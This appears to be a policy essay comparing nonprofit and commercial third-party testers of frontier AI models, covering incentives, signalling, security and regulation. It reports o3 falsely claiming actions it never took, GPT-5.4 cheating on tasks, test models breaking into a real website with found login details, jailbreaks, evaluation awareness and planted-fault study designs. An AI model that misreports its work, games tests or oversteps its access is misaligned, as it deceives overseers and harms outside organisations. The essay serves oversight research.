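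Deep access does not always have this drawback. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR stated that the four companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from the exceptions noted in the text. In its June 2026 progress report, METR told supporters that the access had let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. The difference may be because the speed of a company's research is probably a more sensitive commercial secret than the behavior of its AI agents.

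### Whether critics were asked back

METR kept getting work from two developers after criticising them, a counterexample to the incentive model, under which critical testers should get less work. It complained in April 2025 that it had been given too little time to test o3, but OpenAI brought it back for GPT-5 that summer and supplied all the key background information it asked for. After the critical review in May 2026, Anthropic had METR test Claude Opus 5.5 before release and review two sections of its next risk report.

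METR's fame probably protects it, though, so a little-known firm that wrote the same things might fare worse.

The model also predicts that donors might reward alarm. METR has published many reassuring findings. In November 2025, it described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a low-risk incremental improvement. That post began by disclosing that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the previous six months, so reassuring findings had not stopped donors from funding it. But METR had also warned about rogue deployments in those six months, and the total does not show which kind of finding its donors valued.

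### Transluce and Apollo

Transluce tested a version of o3 before its release in April 2025. It reported that the model often claimed to have taken actions it had not, such as running code on a laptop it did not have, and then defended these claims when challenged. OpenAI later acknowledged in the GPT-5 card that o3 had sometimes made false claims about its actions. It also reported that o3 was deceptive in 47 percent of coding tests built around an obstacle the model could not overcome, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5. OpenAI could use Transluce's adverse finding to improve its next model.

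Apollo Research has been candid about the weakness of its earlier work. In September 2026, it wrote that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught recent incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had run such tests for years. The admission also supports the case for the embedded access that Apollo wanted, so it was less damaging to Apollo than it might seem.

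The next day Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse. Warning about the whole industry is easier than warning about one client, since no single company has much reason to take offence. Hobbhahn's warning may also interest people in Apollo's monitoring product. Apollo's complaint in December about OpenAI's narrow access is better evidence of candour, because Apollo was still working with OpenAI.

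### What contractors publish

Some contractors' reports on their clients are friendly and brief, with some mild criticism, like Irregular's post on GPT-5. Harsher findings seem more likely to reach the public through the client. For example, two outside red-teaming groups spent two weeks attacking the connections between ChatGPT and other services, and reported 47 findings. OpenAI identified ten as notable, changed some of its safeguards before release and planned further work on the rest.

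This fits the incentive model, in which contractors are most candid about flaws the developer can fix before release. The two groups may have been completely candid with OpenAI, but the public learned how many findings there were and not what they were, and OpenAI decided which ten were notable.

A contractor has less room to please every client when it ranks their models, because it can't put them all first. The GPT-5 card includes a Gray Swan benchmark in which OpenAI's model resisted hidden malicious instructions better than any other. Gray Swan advertises that every major frontier lab trusts it, so the result probably reflected badly on some of its other customers. But developers can still choose which rankings to print, and OpenAI had an obvious reason to print one that it had won.

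Harsh results about companies that are not clients deserve more caution. A security firm that breaks a non-client's model gets publicity without risking a contract, so a harsh report on that model shows little about how the firm reports on paying clients. Someone would have to compare its reports on clients and non-clients, using the same test and the same standard for calling a result serious, to find out.

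The same comparison is possible in principle for METR. It lists 15 model evaluations, 12 carried out in partnership with the developer and three, covering models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, without any company's involvement. Comparing METR's wording in the two groups could test the prediction that it writes more bluntly when no developer can withdraw its access. But the Chinese models were also weaker than the best American ones of the time, which would affect what an honest tester wrote about them.

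### Testers without names

In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI names nine of the 11 organisations that tested the model, including Microsoft and the two government bodies. It does not name the two groups behind the 47 findings. One card can't show how common anonymous testers are across the industry, and nobody seems to have published a count.

OpenAI also used more than 400 individual testers and experts, who worked more than 5,000 hours in total. It contracted 19 people with doctorates in biology, for example, to look for jailbreaks that could help with biological weapons. People with that knowledge may have good reasons to stay anonymous, but a company that sells security testing has much weaker ones. Without the company's name, readers can't check whether it has other business with the developer or whether the developer hires it again.

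A tester's name matters most when the tester makes a serious mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during hacking tests that one outside partner had built. The tests were supposed to be simulations without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected the model to the open internet. The introduction refers to "the same evaluation partner" and doesn't name it. Other developers that use this partner, and anyone who relies on its results, would want to know who it is.

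Anthropic found the fourth case only because it was gathering transcripts to share with METR. It had missed the case in its first search of about 141,000 transcripts, and it then widened the search to about 481 million. Preparing for an outside reviewer therefore exposed a problem before the reviewer had published anything, a benefit that a comparison of published reports would not show.

METR has disclosed security failures of its own. In August 2026 it announced that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR did not believe they had reached any sensitive information. The announcement is decent evidence of candour, because it was embarrassing for a group that asks companies to trust it with their secrets.

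### What the comparison cannot settle

Most of the public evidence that nonprofits are more candid than contractors comes from METR, so the difference may be mostly between METR and all the other testers. SecureBio, a nonprofit, and Irregular, a contractor, look much more alike in candor. OpenAI's system card is the main source for what each found about GPT-5, and it gives figures for both.

Unpublished work could also make contractors look much less critical than nonprofits when the two are equally critical. Suppose that 30 percent of each group's reports are harsh, and that nonprofits publish everything while contractors' clients let them publish 90 percent of their mild reports and 10 percent of their harsh ones. Out of every 100 contractor reports, 63 mild ones and 3 harsh ones would appear. Fewer than 5 percent of contractors' published reports would then be harsh, compared with 30 percent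 of nonprofits'.

Developers also choose which testers do which jobs. If they ask nonprofits to examine public safety claims and hire contractors mostly for internal work, the two groups will produce different kinds of reports even if they have the same motives and staff.

### A fairer comparison

An experiment that varied who paid the testers would also need a model with known faults, so that researchers could distinguish a tester that missed a fault from one that found it but didn't report it. A developer could deliberately train in, say, ten faults, such as a phrase that switches off the model's refusals or a tendency to give false reports about failed tasks. The developer would never release this model, so it would have little reason to redact what testers wrote about the faults.

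A neutral body would then recruit contractors and nonprofits, decide by lottery whether the developer or a common fund paid each one, and give them all the same access, time and publication terms. This would separate the effect of being a contractor from the effect of taking the developer's money, which existing reports cannot do. METR and others that refuse developers' fees would have to accept one for the study, or join only the group paid by the fund.

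Each tester would give the neutral body a private list of every fault it found, and then write a public report. The number of faults on the private list would measure the tester's skill, and the share that also appeared in the public report would measure its candour. Judges who did not know who wrote each report could score how clearly it described the faults.

The study would have to be fairly large. If nonprofits published 80 percent of the faults they found and contractors only 60 percent, researchers would need about 80 discovered faults on each side to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With eight discoveries per tester, that means ten contractors and ten nonprofits. The study would actually need more testers than that, because a tester that hides one fault is more likely to hide another, and there might not be even ten capable testers of each type. Testers would also report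 more candidly if they knew they were being studied. To reduce this problem, they could agree in advance to have one of their ordinary jobs over the next two years included in the study, without knowing which one.

A cheaper study could use real reports. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's unredacted report as well as the public one. If the committee also received both versions of contractors' reports, an independent researcher could compare them for each tester and count the findings missing from the public version. This would show what the developer removed, but it would miss any finding that the tester left out of both versions.

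## Why a developer picks one type of tester

Developers seldom explain why they chose one tester over another, so outsiders have to infer the reasons from the jobs developers assign, the qualities they ask for and the testers they keep using. These choices make more sense if developers have two separate aims, finding flaws to fix before release and gaining the trust of people outside the company. A contractor is often better for the first, and a nonprofit known for criticism is often better for the second.

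The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the industry's reasons for using outside testers. They can supplement a developer's staff, confirm that its tests support its conclusions, or test the same claims with their own methods. Supplementing the staff helps the developer find flaws, while confirming its conclusions mostly helps it convince others. Testing with independent methods can serve either purpose, depending on whether anyone outside the company sees the results.

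OpenAI's categories of outside testing divide less neatly. It commissions independent evaluations, asks outsiders to review its methods, and has subject experts probe its models. The experts mainly give OpenAI scores and comments to act on, while an independent evaluator makes its own claim, which OpenAI can cite. The review of gpt-oss served both purposes, because it changed OpenAI's procedure and showed readers which advice OpenAI had rejected.

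### Finding flaws

A developer looking for flaws needs many skilled people for a short time. If it hired a dozen chemical weapons experts to test each of six releases a year for three weeks, they would have 18 weeks of work and nothing to do for the other 34. A contractor can assign them to other clients in between. The Frontier Model Forum also values outside testers because a developer can't keep a large permanent team for every risk. It adds that they may be particularly helpful in classified fields, where a defence contractor is more likely than a charity to have staff with security clearances.

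The developer also wants the attacks themselves. OpenAI distinguishes red teaming from its other outside assessments partly because red teaming supplies data for new evaluations. The developer can also use the attacks to train its safeguards, as Gray Swan does for its own products.

An evaluator whose job is to convince the public may need to keep its test material away from the developer, because a good score would mean little if the developer had trained on the questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, point out that evaluators also have privacy needs, such as protecting held-out test sets. A developer looking for flaws, however, would want to keep every transcript. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators could ask it not to retain their inputs and outputs, though this was not always technically possible before release.

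Secrecy also matters more when the flaws are still unfixed, and a commercial contractor is more likely than a nonprofit to accept a job it can never write about.

However, none of this work requires a commercial contractor. Staff at METR, a nonprofit, found vulnerabilities in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents. Contractors have a much greater advantage when a developer needs many people quickly than when it needs a few people with rare skills.

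### The signalling argument

A developer that wants outsiders to believe its safety claims has a reason to choose a harsh tester. The argument has five premises.

1. The developer knows more than outsiders do about how safe its model is.
2. Outsiders discount its reassurances, because a developer with a dangerous model would offer the same ones.
3. A favourable report changes their minds only if the tester would probably have written an unfavourable one about a dangerous model.
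4. Outsiders can tell which testers would do that, mainly from what those testers have published before.
5. The developer gains more from being believed than it risks losing from a harsh report.

Nonprofits tend to have more public credibility than contractors, though not because of their legal form. They publish more, so people can see that they have criticised developers before, and a group that refuses fees is harder to accuse of selling its approval. A contractor may have been just as harsh in private, but private criticism doesn't improve its public reputation.

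A strict tester's approval reassures outsiders more than a lenient tester's. In an invented example, outsiders think a model has a 70 percent chance of being safe. A lenient tester passes every safe model and 90 percent of dangerous ones, so its approval raises their estimate only to 72 percent. A strict tester passes 95 percent of safe models and 20 percent of dangerous ones, so its approval raises their estimate to 92 percent.

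A developer's decision to hire a strict tester can also be evidence that its model is safe. If a pass is worth $50 million to the developer and a failure costs it $100 million, a developer with a safe model expects to gain $42.5 million by hiring the strict tester. One with a dangerous model expects to lose $70 million, so only the first should be willing to take the test.

Developers seem to value being believed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which a company adopts a responsible practice and market-like forces push its competitors to copy it. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media. AI researchers choosing an employer are a good audience for this kind of signal, because many know which testers are strict.

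When six companies signed the White House's accord on AI safety in September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, linked the accord's audits and controls to the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

A developer could try to convince people by publishing its evidence, but some of it would help rivals or criminals. Apollo Research argues that an independent group can solve this by reading the sensitive material and reporting only its conclusion. The more evidence stays secret, the more the conclusion depends on the reputation of whoever read it, which strengthens the case for choosing a known critic.

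The argument's weakest assumption is that developers know how safe their models are. Anthropic, for example, found one of its security incidents only while gathering transcripts for METR. A developer that wrongly believes its model is safe would also hire a strict tester, so hiring one is better evidence that the developer is confident than that the model is safe. This doesn't make the strict tester's verdict less valuable.

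### Friendly critics and restricted views

A developer might instead pick a critic that the public considers strict but the developer knows to be friendly. The public would trust the critic's findings, and the developer would run little risk of a harsh report. SE Gyges thinks METR is this sort of critic because of its ties to Anthropic.

In October and November 2026, METR found serious weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning but agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. That combination suits a developer very well, because the criticism makes the agreement more believable, though METR may simply have been right both times. A finding that a developer's current models posed a high risk of catastrophe would be a harder test of the developer, and nobody yet knows whether a developer would publish that finding, act on it and invite METR back.

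A developer can also hire an honest critic and restrict what it sees. If the strict tester gets so little access that it now passes 70 percent of dangerous models, readers who know about the restriction should be only 76 percent confident after a pass. Readers who don't know will still be 92 percent confident. In that case, a developer with a dangerous model will expect to gain $5 million from a test it would previously have avoided, and a pass will no longer separate safe developers from dangerous ones.

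Such restrictions are common. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, concludes that METR, Apollo and the US government's testing centre lack the time and model access for rigorous tests. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey of developers, OpenAI reported that no outside evaluator had more than three weeks of continuous access before the release in question. OpenAI capped how many queries evaluators could send, although it allowed them more than ordinary users, and it had the final say over what its system cards included.

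Later access has been deeper, but the developer still controls what the public learns. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. That right protects the assessment's credibility, because readers can discount a conclusion if they know it relies on evidence they can't see.

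Some developers don't try to send a signal. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, told the Future of Life Institute that it intended to share its model with certain independent organisations but preferred not to name them. An unnamed tester can still find flaws, but the developer can't benefit from its reputation. Elon Musk's xAI said it had commissioned no outside tests of dangerous capabilities before release.

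### What developers ask for

The criteria that developers publish are mostly about method and skill. The most detailed are in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026). OpenAI wants each report to state the claim the test was meant to support, such as that a model can do something, that a safeguard works, or that one model beats another. The report should also describe the model's budget and its "harness", the software that lets the model use tools and work through a long task.

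These details can greatly change a result. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, and scores were still rising at 100 million. A tester that stopped at 10 million would have made the model look safer than it was. OpenAI therefore gives evaluators guidance on getting the strongest performance from its models, and asks them to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its coding agent.

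OpenAI also wants testers to check whether a score accurately reflects a model's abilities. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but human reviewers found that the model had cheated on some tasks, and METR lowered the estimate to about six hours. Apollo found no sign that GPT-5.5 deliberately underperformed when a good score might lead to restrictions on it. But in 52 percent of the samples from that test, the model's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected it was in an alignment evaluation.

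None of these criteria favours a charity over a company. The testers OpenAI holds up as examples are METR, Apollo and the UK institute, none of which is a consultancy or security firm. OpenAI may rate those three most highly, or they may only have published enough detail to discuss. The playbook also leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, which METR and Apollo specialise in.

OpenAI's examples are some evidence that the company will publicise unwelcome findings. It reports that the UK institute built a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. METR's correction is weaker evidence, because it made a model look less capable of working alone.

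The Frontier Model Forum asks for independent judgment, technical rigour, relevant expertise and recommendations that a developer can act on. The requirement for actionable recommendations favours testers who think about what the client can fix. A reviewer may be right to conclude that a model shouldn't exist yet, but a product team can do little with that advice.

Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. Neither this criterion nor Anthropic's rules on independence exclude companies.

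### Anthropic's commitment and the testers developers use

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. According to the commitment as quoted by SE Gyges, the evaluators' role includes checking that the company keeps its safety promises, reporting incidents, and assessing the training process as well as finished models. Amodei wanted every frontier developer to do the same, but said Anthropic would start without waiting for them. He named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator, four months after METR published its critical review of an Anthropic risk report.

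That timing fits the signalling argument. A company that mainly wanted comfort would be unlikely to choose METR as its example. But few groups have METR's skills, so Anthropic may have had little choice if it wanted deep technical work.

On 18 September Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture as a step towards the same commitment. It gave a different kind of reason for this choice, saying that Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI and can apply what it has learned to the evaluations. That experience does little to show that Accenture would criticise a business partner in public, but it could plausibly help Accenture find flaws that METR would miss. For example, an agent might behave well in a test but mishandle a bank's records.

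In October, Anthropic said METR had begun work and would publish the results of its risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices, and Anthropic could require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic was also in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

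Hugging Face is a company, but it hosts models that compete with Anthropic's. If Anthropic chose it as a tester, critics could not easily accuse it of depending on Anthropic's success, though it might be biased against Anthropic. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

The three developers with the best-documented arrangements all use both types.

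| Developer | Commercial testers | Nonprofits and hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Irregular, Gray Swan, Goodfire | METR, SecureBio, FAR.AI, Apollo, Transluce |
| Anthropic | Accenture, Irregular, Deloitte | METR, SecureBio |
| Google DeepMind | Irregular | Epoch AI; METR, for its report on four developers |

The table is a rough guide to developers' preferences, because they disclose only some of their testers. It suggests that developers choose testers by subject more than by legal form. Irregular tests models' hacking ability for all three companies, and SecureBio tests biological risk for two of them. A developer that wants the best-known test of virology knowledge has to work with a nonprofit, even if it generally prefers contractors.

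Apollo Research argues for outside specialists in detecting scheming models because detection takes different skills from building models, and no developer gains a commercial advantage from having the best detectors. An outside group can gather the experts and spread their work over several developers. It needs several developers as clients, because one would not justify the effort.

### Security

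Each outside tester increases the risk that an unreleased model or a dangerous finding will leak. The Frontier Model Forum wants testers to show that they can protect sensitive information before they receive any, and then to receive only what they need. This rule is sensible, but the developer decides what a tester needs. A developer that wanted to exclude a critic or tell it very little could give security as the reason.

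Deeper tests carry more risk. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that outsiders need to examine the inside of a model as well as its answers, and discuss how to protect both the evaluators and the developer's data during remote work. A large consultancy can afford secure facilities more easily than a small nonprofit. At an organisation of METR's size, three full-time security engineers would be nearly a tenth of the staff.

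Two incidents in July 2026 showed that a test can put people outside it at risk, as well as confidential information. OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that its models had reached the public internet during external tests of their hacking ability and had gone beyond what the testers intended. Both tests used models with reduced safeguards.

The UK's AI Security Institute ran one of the tests and gave the models internet access so that they would work as a real attacker does. It later identified 19 events in which models exceeded the scope of the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used real accounts and services outside the simulated network, and the rest involved another developer's models. The institute had not told the models exactly how they could use the internet, and it thinks this may have contributed.

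Irregular, the commercial security firm, ran the other test, which was supposed to have no internet connection, but the firm had misconfigured the environment. The invented name of a target happened to match a real website, and the model broke into that site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. It also found and used the site's login details. Irregular paused the tests, and the affected organisations were told.

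The institute's monitoring detected the problem three days after the test began, and its staff contained it within about an hour. The institute told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after finding the problem. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, and also disclosed related incidents in the same environment involving other developers' models. OpenAI named both testers and said it looked forward to working with them again, so Irregular did not immediately lose its client over the mistake.

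OpenAI promised to review how it identifies risky tests, agrees on their scope, and decides when a tester may use the internet or a model with lowered safeguards. The review would also cover isolation, login details, monitoring, the conditions for stopping a test, and how quickly testers must report an incident. Irregular was preparing a paper on running such tests safely.

No safety nonprofit was involved in either incident, but this is poor evidence that nonprofits are more careful. OpenAI has Irregular and government institutes run many of its hacking tests, so those testers have more chances to make this mistake than nonprofits do. A developer comparing testers should ask each one how it isolates a model and who watches the test, since neither can be reliably inferred from a tester's legal form.

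One solution is for the developer to host the testers. Anthropic supplies METR's staff with equipment and workspace, so a small nonprofit does not need to build its own secure facilities. This removes one of the large contractors' advantages, but it also makes the nonprofit depend on the developer for equipment and workspace as well as access to its models.

### Politics and law

Outsiders disagree about which testers are credible, though the signalling argument assumes they agree. A harsh METR report may persuade researchers who have followed METR's work, but a White House official who considers the safety groups too close to developers may see it as a dispute within one movement. That official might give more weight to a report from a contractor such as Booz Allen.

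Booz Allen would be more independent of AI developers than of the US government, which provides most of its revenue. No developer could do it much harm by dropping it, but it has a strong reason to care what the administration in office thinks. If the White House wanted reassurance about a model, Booz Allen would be under pressure to give it. METR would mostly escape that pressure because its donors are private.

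The administration has left the choice of testers largely to the companies. An official told Curi that the companies had the most expertise and needed to agree on what they wanted. There were also less conventional suggestions. Musk proposed that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, and another idea was to enlist the programmer John Carmack. Rivals would have no reason to be lenient, but they would be tempted to exaggerate each other's flaws and copy each other's methods.

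*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the September accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

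The change could be large for some of these companies, such as SpaceX, which now owns xAI. In the 2025 survey, xAI reported no outside tests of dangerous capabilities. The short deadline also favours testers that can sign a contract in a few weeks, as large consultancies are used to doing. In January, a nonprofit may still be negotiating its right to publish.

A company may also hire an auditor only because it is required to or has promised to, and then it may want neither a thorough search for flaws nor a famous critic. If a careful audit costs $5 million, a superficial one costs $500,000, and either would meet the obligation, the company will be tempted to buy the cheaper one. Commercial auditors have noticed this temptation. Desai calls the accord's treatment of assessments a loophole, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that rules would protect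 careful auditors from being underbid by careless ones. The auditors are right about the temptation, though those who expect to comply with such rules would also profit from them.

Once every company has promised an audit, the promise will also stop distinguishing one from another. Outsiders will have to look at whom each company chose and what it lets the auditor see. Amodei wants legislation that requires both audits and embedded evaluators. If it passed, Anthropic could no longer show its confidence just by admitting evaluators, though its rivals would have to admit them too.

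The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers another reason to use outside testers. It asks signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searched early and found nobody suitable. The code does not require the evaluator to be a charity.

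American and European officials may come to prefer different testers, because the European AI Office already uses METR and Transluce, while some in Washington want alternatives to such groups. A developer that sells in both places has a reason to hire more than one type of tester.

### The case for using both

Using both types also makes it more likely that someone finds a serious flaw. If a contractor finds 60 percent of the serious flaws in a model's safeguards, and a nonprofit finds 40 percent of both the flaws the contractor found and those it missed, together they find 76 percent. In practice their findings may overlap more, because they recruit from the same small field. The gain is largest when their methods differ, for example when thousands of contestants attack a model while a few researchers read its reasoning.

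The Frontier Model Forum says that confidence in a model should rise when independent testers reach similar conclusions by different methods. A pass from both Booz Allen, a contractor, and METR, a nonprofit, might convince people who would believe only one of them.

A developer could assign testing jobs to suit itself. For example, it could have a contractor examine its most worrying system in private, give a famous critic a narrow, safer question, and then name both in the system card. Readers would assume the critic had checked everything. To prevent this, the card should state which tester did which job and who assigned the jobs.

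A better arrangement would let the nonprofit read the contractor's private reports. If a security firm gave a developer 50 findings, METR or a similar group could check a sample and publish how many the developer had fixed, without describing any flaw that remained open. The contractor could still work quickly and privately, and the public would learn whether the developer had acted on its findings. The contractor would also have more reason to be candid, because a second expert might notice if it had understated a problem.

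Contractors would probably object to showing their methods to another tester, particularly one that might compete for the same work. Developers might ask for fewer frank internal reports, for fear of embarrassment once a critic had read them. An inexpensive trial with one contractor, one nonprofit and findings about problems the developer had already fixed would show whether these concerns are serious.
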